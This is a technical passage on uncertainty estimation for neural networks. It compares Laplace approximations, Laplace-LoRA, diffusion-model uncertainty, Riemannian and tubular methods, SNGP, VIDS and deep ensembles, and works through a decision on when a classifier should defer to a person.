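Laplace-LoRA lowers the calibration error on every set, by more than half on the ARC questions but only about 30% on law. The model remains badly overconfident on the more distant subjects. In engineering, an accuracy of 39% and a calibration error of 0.255 suggest an average confidence of about 65%. Assigning 25% to each of the four options would give a negative log-likelihood of 1.39, which is better than the corrected model achieves in health, engineering or law.

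The last-layer version barely helped in this comparison, perhaps partly because the researchers set the prior precision by the evidence method. When they used validation data instead, at another point in training, the last-layer version lowered the error on OpenBookQA from 0.098 to 0.054, compared with 0.035 for the full version and 0.072 for temperature scaling. On ARC-Challenge, after fine-tuning on that set, temperature scaling was the best of the three. Yang and colleagues report that with this tuning, both Laplace versions typically still did better than the other methods under shift.

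Computing the curvature used only 1% to 5% more memory than fine-tuning alone and, if done once, took about 1% more time. These figures do not include making predictions. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that Laplace-LoRA needs a backward pass through the model for each test input, which limits its use where computing resources are scarce. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) notes that Laplace-LoRA does little for accuracy. In the OpenBookQA test, accuracy was 78.7% before the correction and 78.9% after.

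LoRA multiplies two matrices, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. The error bars can therefore also depend on which pair fine-tuning returns, as in the earlier examples with two weights.

### Newer methods for fine-tuning

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues set the prior precision before fine-tuning begins. If the entries of both small matrices have mean zero and variance σ², and the matrices have rank r, each entry of their product has variance rσ⁴. Most software also multiplies the product by c/r for some constant c, which changes the variance to c²σ⁴/r. Keeping this variance fixed when the rank rises from 4 to 16 requires halving the prior precision, 1/σ². They can therefore use one estimate of the variance for every rank.

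The estimate comes from pairs of training examples. For each pair, the method multiplies the original model's two residuals and compares the result with the inner product of the two gradients. If two examples have similar gradients and the model's predictions are too low for both, one change in the weights could correct both errors. Many such pairs suggest that fine-tuning will require large changes, so the prior should be wide. Random label errors are independent between examples and cancel on average.

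On RoBERTa-large, an older language model, this method gave better calibration and log-likelihood than the trained weights alone or the evidence method, and its out-of-distribution detection was competitive. But for classifiers, this method linearizes the probabilities, so examples the original model classifies with near certainty have tiny gradients and contribute little.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) instead builds uncertainty into fine-tuning by learning a distribution over the weight changes. It reports strong calibration under distribution shift in experiments on models with up to 30 billion weights. Laplace-LoRA remains a common baseline, and *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) includes its linearized form in a benchmark for models that process both text and images. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) computes the same kind of Kronecker-factored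 curvature for an existing diffusion language model without fine-tuning it first. Diffusion language models fill in or revise many tokens at each step instead of writing from left to right.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a sample, such as an image. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current sample xₜ, and the model computes

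next sample = aₜxₜ − bₜ × predicted noise + fresh random noise

where aₜ and bₜ are fixed numbers. The fresh noise makes the samples vary even if the weights are known exactly, so it counts as aleatoric uncertainty.

Gupta, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, separate this variation from uncertainty about the weights. They hold the random noise fixed and update a covariance Cₜ at every step:

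next covariance = aₜ²Cₜ + bₜ² JₜSJₜ'

Here Jₜ contains the gradients of the predicted noise with respect to the weights. The uncertainty score of the finished sample is the sum of the variances in the last covariance.

This recursion leaves out the covariance between the error already in the sample and the new error from the same weights. In the survival example, the corresponding term accounts for 90% of the variance. The researchers measured this covariance in two small diffusion models by drawing weights from the Gaussian, and found that it changed the score by less than 0.01% on average. Their theoretical argument is weaker because it shows only that the covariance shrinks at the same rate as the variance the recursion keeps, so the covariance could still be large in comparison.

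The recursion also ignores that the predicted noise depends on the current sample, which lets later steps correct earlier errors. Suppose the training data follow a standard Gaussian and the network predicts the noise as well as possible. An error that enters when only 1% of the sample's variance comes from the data shrinks to a tenth of its size by the last step, but the recursion multiplies it by ten. The test of the missing covariance does not detect this, because it measures only the direct effect of the weights on the predicted noise. The score may still rank samples correctly, but its size is not a reliable error bar.

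Gupta and colleagues' method, FLARE, reduces the computation by treating a random subset of weights from all layers as uncertain and fixing the rest. They prove that the error in the total variance shrinks with the square root of the number of weights in the subset, but the theorem requires more weights than training outputs. Their smallest time-series experiment had 5,000 sequences of ten values, or 50,000 outputs, and a network with fewer than 10,000 weights, so the theorem does not apply if the curvature matrix uses all the training data. The proof also assigns zero variance to directions that the data leave unconstrained, as some low-rank methods do.

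The researchers tested the method by generating artificial time series and discarding the most uncertain half. For chirps, which are waves with a rising frequency, they discarded the most uncertain three quarters. They then trained a second network to tell the remaining samples from real training data. The table shows how much of that network's advantage over guessing disappeared, so 100% would mean it could no longer tell the two apart. BayesDiff is an earlier method that also uses a last-layer Laplace approximation but includes the random noise in its variance.

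| Data | BayesDiff | Last-layer version | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sine waves | 13% | 47% | 93% |
| Chirps | 42% | 59% | 74% |
| Fading sine waves | 10% | −19% | 85% |

For the fading waves, the paper's text gives 76% instead of 85%, but either result is far better than those of the other methods. When uncertainty was restricted to the last layer, filtering made the results in that test worse, because the samples it kept were easier to identify as artificial than the unfiltered ones. In a separate experiment with points in nine clusters, FLARE gave high uncertainty to generated points that fell between the clusters, while BayesDiff and the last-layer version did not.

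All of these results concern the ranking of samples from small models, the largest with 72,496 weights, and none of the experiments involved images.

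## Repairing or replacing the estimate

A repair helps only if it matches the cause of the error, and fixing one error can expose another that had been canceling it. The table gives the least demanding repair for each cause.

| Cause | Symptom | Cheapest repair | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated probability | Tiny error bar on the probability, wide one on the logit | Linearize the logit, then convert it | Errors in the covariance S |
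| Wrong scale of S | Poor calibration on validation data | Rescale S to fit those data | Directions that validation data don't test |
| Simplified S | Error bars change when S covers more layers or directions | Leave omitted directions at the prior variance | Dependence on the assumed prior |
| Gaussian reaches weights that the data rule out | Sampled Laplace loses accuracy on familiar inputs | Predict with the linearized network | Nonlinear effects at unfamiliar inputs |
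| Neglected curvature | Linear and sampled error bars agree on familiar inputs but not here | Add a second-order term | Higher-order terms and the Gaussian's shape |
| Variance doesn't grow away from the data | Strange inputs get ordinary error bars | Add a feature-distance detector | How wrong the prediction is |
| Only one solution considered | Retrained networks disagree by more than the error bar | Train a few more networks | Errors that all the networks share |
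| Bias | Confident mistakes on labeled shifted inputs | Retrain with those labels | Shifts that the labels don't cover |

The first four repairs need little or no new training, so they are worth trying before the others. Rescaling S alone greatly improved calibration in Malmström and colleagues' tests.

### Second-order corrections

A user can estimate the neglected second-order term without computing second derivatives. For each draw δ from the Gaussian, the user runs the network at ŵ + δ and at ŵ − δ. The linear terms cancel in the average of the two outputs:

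½[f(x; ŵ + δ) + f(x; ŵ − δ)] − f(x; ŵ) ≈ ½δ'H(x)δ

The mean of this quantity over many draws is the shift in the average output, and its variance is the amount to add to g'Sg. For the earlier product of two weights, w₂w₁x, this gives the exact error bar.

The correction moves the estimate toward sampled Laplace, so it can introduce that method's underfitting. In the earlier example, a × ReLU(bx), the correction changes the prediction for the familiar input from 1.00 ± 0.10, which was about right, to 0.50 ± 0.71. The correction therefore makes sense only if sampled Laplace predicts familiar inputs about as well as the trained weights do.

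### Following the curved valley of the loss

Riemannian Laplace methods keep the original network but bend the draws so that they stay where the training loss is low. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, treat the training loss as a landscape above the space of weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Draw a vector from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian.
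2. Use it as a starting velocity at the trained weights, and follow the straightest possible path along the surface of the landscape for one unit of time.
3. Run the original network with the weights at the end of the path, and average the predictions over many draws.

A path's length includes the climb as well as the change in the weights, so a draw that goes uphill changes the weights less.

In the earlier single-weight example with ten training examples of one class, the trained weight of 4.1 is only 1.8 error bars above zero, so 3.3% of ordinary draws are negative. But the loss rises by 6.4 between there and zero, which makes the path over the surface 8.3 units long, or 3.7 error bars, so only 0.01% of the Riemannian draws are negative, close to the exact 0.005%. The limiting confidence far from the data rises from 0.967 to 0.9999.

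But the correction depends on the units of the weights. If the input were measured in units 100 times larger, the weight would be 410 instead of 4.1, a climb of 6.4 would hardly lengthen the path, and the share of negative draws would return to 3.3%. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026), which applies the method to generative models, describes it as keeping draws in regions of high posterior density, but this example shows it doesn't always do so.

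Bergamin and colleagues tested the method on a small convolutional network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. The negative log-likelihood was 0.115 with Riemannian draws, 0.167 with the trained weights alone, 0.204 with linearized Laplace and 0.871 with sampled Laplace. The order was the same on Fashion-MNIST. The method was also less sensitive to the prior. On a small two-class problem, linearized Laplace's negative log-likelihood rose from 0.325 to 0.403 when the prior precision was not tuned, while the Riemannian method's stayed at about 0.286.

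These tests used ordinary test data, so they don't measure how the method behaves under shift. Each draw also requires solving a differential equation, which takes longer with more training examples and weights. Using a random fifth of the training data for each path saved time but raised the MNIST figure to 0.170, no better than the trained weights alone. Bergamin and colleagues add that the method works poorly when the curvature matrix is nearly singular, because the starting velocities become huge. Nearly singular matrices are common in networks with many unconstrained weights.

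*Walking on the Fiber* (2025) proposes another geometric sampling method and reports that it captures the uncertainty in a gap between training examples.

### The tubular method

*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* follows the valley once and reuses the result for every draw. For a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights trained on CIFAR-100, it works as follows:

1. Starting at the trained weights, find the direction in which the loss is flattest, and take a small step of 0.01 along it.
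2. Correct the step by moving downhill at right angles to it, back to the valley floor.
3. Update a set of 30 steep directions that cross the valley, and compute the covariance along them.
4. Repeat 40 times, storing each point with its directions and covariance.
5. To draw a weight vector, pick a stored point at random and add Gaussian noise along its 30 directions.
6. Recompute the network's normalization statistics on training images, run the original network and average the predictions over 25 draws.

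The next table compares it with other methods. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the AUROC measures how well each method detects SVHN house numbers. Both ordinary Laplace methods cover only the last layer, and the linearized version uses the probit formula.

| Method | CIFAR-100, calibration error | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-10, calibration error | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 0.095 | 0.803 | 0.030 | 0.909 |
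| Sampled Laplace | 0.263 | 0.845 | 0.168 | 0.904 |
| Linearized Laplace | 0.364 | 0.874 | 0.022 | 0.912 |
| Tubular | 0.017 | 0.826 | 0.006 | 0.936 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.016 | 0.884 | 0.007 | 0.950 |

The tubular method is as well calibrated as the ensemble on ordinary images and needs one training run instead of five. However, on CIFAR-100 it detects house numbers less well than linearized Laplace does, even though linearized Laplace is badly calibrated.

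The calibration comparison is not entirely fair to linearized Laplace. At 74% accuracy, overconfidence could produce a calibration error of at most 0.26, so an error of 0.364 means the classifier was far too unsure. The tubular method's width was chosen on validation data, and rescaling S on validation data might have fixed much of linearized Laplace's error. Sampled and linearized Laplace should also agree when only the last layer is uncertain, but their calibration errors on CIFAR-10 were 0.168 and 0.022 when the paper sampled the logits for both. The two probably had different settings.

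The weaker detection on CIFAR-100 may come from the directions the tube leaves out. The paper argues that the spread across the valley also covers other flat directions, but the algorithm builds that spread from the steepest directions, so nearly all of the 11 million directions get no variance. As with Laplace diffusion, this removes uncertainty that unfamiliar inputs should have. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, instead projects onto the unconstrained directions, as sketched Lanczos does, and reports state-of-the-art calibration and out-of-distribution detection for large models.

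The method also needs much more storage than the ensemble. The paper's count of 40 stored weight vectors, compared with five for the ensemble, leaves out the 30 directions stored for each point, each as long as the weight vector. At four bytes per number, the method needs about 55 gigabytes and the ensemble needs 0.2.

### Self-supervised Laplace

Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate how plausible an outcome y is at input x without building a Gaussian over the weights. Their method, SSLA, adds the pair (x, y) to the training data and refits the model. If the original data contain little information about x, the model can fit many values of y without fitting the other examples much worse, so the predictive distribution is wide.

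The log of the predictive density at y is approximately the sum of four terms:

- the change in the log-likelihood of the original training data
- the change in the log of the prior density of the weights
- the log-likelihood of y under the refitted weights
- minus half the change in the log-determinant of the curvature matrix

The derivation still uses two Gaussian integrals, one around the original weights and one around the refitted weights, but the method never stores or samples from a Gaussian over the weights.

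Suppose the model is a single unknown mean with a flat prior, estimated from four observations with noise variance 1. If a new observation y lies a distance r from their average, refitting with y included moves the estimated mean by r/5. This lowers the log-likelihood of the original data by 0.08r², and the new observation contributes −0.32r². The total, −0.4r², is the log-density of a Gaussian with variance 1.25, up to a constant. This is exactly the correct predictive variance, with 1 from the noise and 0.25 from the uncertainty about the mean.

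Refitting for every y takes a lot of computation, so the paper also proposes ASSLA, which keeps the original weights. In this example, ASSLA gives a variance of 1, which leaves out the uncertainty about the mean. The printed algorithm for SSLA has the same problem here, because it refits only once, on the model's own prediction. That prediction equals the current mean, so refitting changes nothing. The paper's checks against exact answers started at 20 observations, where leaving out this uncertainty would narrow the error bar by only about 2%.

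In larger tests, some intervals were indeed too narrow. On simulated data with varying noise, nominal 95% intervals contained 76% of observations with ASSLA, 88% to 92% with SSLA and 100% with an ordinary Laplace approximation. ASSLA had the best negative log-likelihood on seven of eight real datasets, where the ordinary Laplace intervals were much too wide. On the eighth, a set of blood tests, ASSLA's 95% intervals contained only 49% of observations, compared with 74% for SSLA and 91% for ordinary Laplace.

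All of these tests were regressions, and none examined distribution shift. Rodemann and colleagues recommend using the methods alongside a detector for out-of-distribution inputs.

### Distance-aware output layers

A last-layer error bar depends on the length and direction of an input's feature vector, not on its distance from the training features. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) makes the output layer depend on distance by replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which nearby inputs have similar outputs.

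Suppose 100 training examples share one point in feature space, the noise variance and prior variance are both 1, and the correlation between outputs at distance d is exp(−d²/2). The posterior variance is 0.0099 at d = 0, 0.64 at d = 1 and 0.98 at d = 2, in every direction. The average logit also returns toward zero as d grows, so with two classes the confidence falls toward 0.5.

This works only if unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. SNGP therefore uses spectral normalization to limit how much each layer can stretch distances. In a residual layer, which outputs x + h(x), this limit also keeps different inputs from collapsing to the same features. If h can stretch distances by a factor of at most 0.5, two inputs stay at least half as far apart after the layer as before it. Over ten such layers, however, the guaranteed minimum distance shrinks to about a thousandth of the original.

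SNGP has to be part of training, whereas the infinite-feature extension can be added to a finished network.

Distance from the training data can also be the wrong measure of how reliable a prediction is. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, describe two logistic regressions, each with one input. In the first, the training data lie near the decision boundary, and the model can predict well even at distant inputs. In the second, the data lie only at the extremes, and the model may predict badly in the middle, where the boundary is.

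### Priors on functions and priors that depend on the input

Linearized Laplace already implies a prior on functions. Before any data, the variance of the output at x is |g(x)|²/α, which depends on the length of the parameter gradient, and few users choose that length deliberately. A function-space prior lets the user specify the function's behavior directly, such as how quickly it can change and what value it returns to far from the data.

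*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* describes FSP-Laplace as adding a training penalty that pulls the network toward a Gaussian process, which can reduce accuracy on the training distribution. The error bars far from the data then reflect the user's assumptions, which may be wrong for the task.

Slavutsky and Blei's method, VIDS, makes the prior depend on the input being predicted. With two classes, their prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation of each class at every training input and at the test input. The pair at the test input multiplies the prior density of a weight vector by p(1 − p), where p is the probability those weights give to one of the classes at that input. This factor is 25 times larger for weights that give 0.5 than for weights that give 0.99. It pulls the prediction toward 0.5 when the data don't determine p, and hardly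 matters when they do.

At full strength, the imaginary observations at the training inputs would also make the classifier's confidence too low on familiar examples. For an example with one real label and one imaginary observation of each class, the best-fitting probability for the labeled class is 2/3. The researchers therefore multiply the term that ties the weights to the prior by 0.001 to 0.01, so the real labels count far more.

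VIDS trains a second network that takes a test input and returns a Gaussian over the last layer's weights. Training this network requires examples of shifted data, so VIDS draws small random samples from the training set. The distributions of these samples differ by chance. Slavutsky and Blei prove that with enough samples, at least one will resemble the real shift, as long as the shifted inputs fall within the range of the training data.

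The number of samples needed can be enormous. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 10% of the training images and 90% of the test images were corrupted. The chance that a random sample of 20 training images contains at least 18 corrupted ones is less than one in a quadrillion.

On a synthetic two-class problem with the middle of the input range missing from training, VIDS had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.099 for SNGP. But SNGP may have been poorly tuned. In the accompanying regression test, its root-mean-square error was 0.49, while always predicting 0.5 would have given about 0.29. On real data, VIDS had the highest accuracy in all six classification tests. Slavutsky and Blei report only accuracy and prediction error for those data, so the results don't show whether VIDS's error bars are reliable under realistic shifts.

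### Deep ensembles

Every method based on one set of trained weights can miss other solutions that fit the data equally well. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting weights.

A user can also compute a Laplace approximation for each network and combine them. The total variance is then the average variance within the networks plus the variance between them. Suppose five networks assign logits of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 to the same input, each with an error bar of 0.5. The average variance within the networks is 0.25 and the variance between them is 2, so the combined error bar is 1.5, compared with 0.5 for any one network.

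Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and they measure the spread only roughly. If the logits of retrained networks follow a Gaussian, their true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the value measured from five networks.

Ensembles can also be overconfident when their members make the same mistake. Suppose several ReLU networks learn the curve 0.43x² − 0.41 between −2 and 2 and continue in nearly straight lines beyond that range. At x = 4 they predict about 4.8, but the true value is 6.5. If their slopes differ by 5%, the spread used as the error bar is about 0.17, a tenth of the actual error.

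Haq (2026), in *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)*, found this pattern in experiments on a step function and a quadratic, where the ensembles' squared errors grew much faster than their variances outside the training range. Haq's own method, which generates a separate distribution over weights for each input, matched its variances to its errors better on those tasks. On a sine wave, however, the method's errors also outgrew its variances, and they increased more than the ensemble's errors did. The networks had only about 1,000 parameters per method, and each ensemble member trained for fewer epochs to keep the total computation equal. The results may therefore understate what a full-sized ensemble can do.

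### A decision for one input

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an input a mean logit of 4, with an error bar of 1 from the linear estimate and 3 from sampling. MacKay's formula converts these to confidences of 0.97 and 0.87, respectively. A detector based on feature distance also flags the input as unfamiliar.

The user should first compare the two error bars on familiar validation inputs. If the bars differ threefold there too and sampled Laplace loses accuracy, the disagreement comes from underfitting, and the linear estimate is better. If the bars agree on familiar inputs, the disagreement is specific to this input. The wider bar is then safer, though not necessarily correct.

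Neither confidence takes the detector into account. Suppose 1% of inputs in use are out-of-distribution, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of ordinary inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 95 unfamiliar ones and 495 ordinary ones, so a flagged input has a 16% chance of being out-of-distribution. If the classifier is right on half of such inputs, the chance that its answer is correct is

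0.84 × 0.97 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.89

with the linear estimate, and 0.81 with the sampled one.

Whether the classifier should answer depends on how much worse a mistake is than withholding the prediction and asking a person. If a mistake is ten times as bad, the classifier should answer only when its chance of being right is above 0.9.

| Cost of a mistake, relative to asking a person | Chance of being right needed | Linear estimate, 0.89 | Sampled estimate, 0.81 |
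|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 0.80 | Answer | Answer |
| 7 times | 0.86 | Answer | Withhold |
| 10 times | 0.90 | Withhold | Withhold |

In the first and last rows, the user doesn't need to know which error bar is right. In the middle row, the check on familiar inputs may show which one is right. If it doesn't, refitting the network or running a small ensemble could help, and without either, the user should withhold the prediction. If the classifier answers and the two error bars agree on familiar inputs, the user should report 0.81 and note that the input was flagged.

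The result depends heavily on how common out-of-distribution inputs are. If they make up 20% of inputs instead of 1%, a flagged input has an 83% chance of being out-of-distribution, and even the linear estimate gives only a 58% chance of a correct answer. The user should then withhold the prediction in all three rows. The user should also withhold it if the flagged input probably belongs to none of the classifier's classes, since any class the classifier chose would be wrong.

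The calculation also assumes that the classifier's confidence is accurate for ordinary inputs that the detector flags by mistake. Those are the most unusual of the ordinary inputs, so the classifier may do worse on them. Labeling a hundred or so flagged inputs would measure accuracy on them directly and make most of these assumptions unnecessary.
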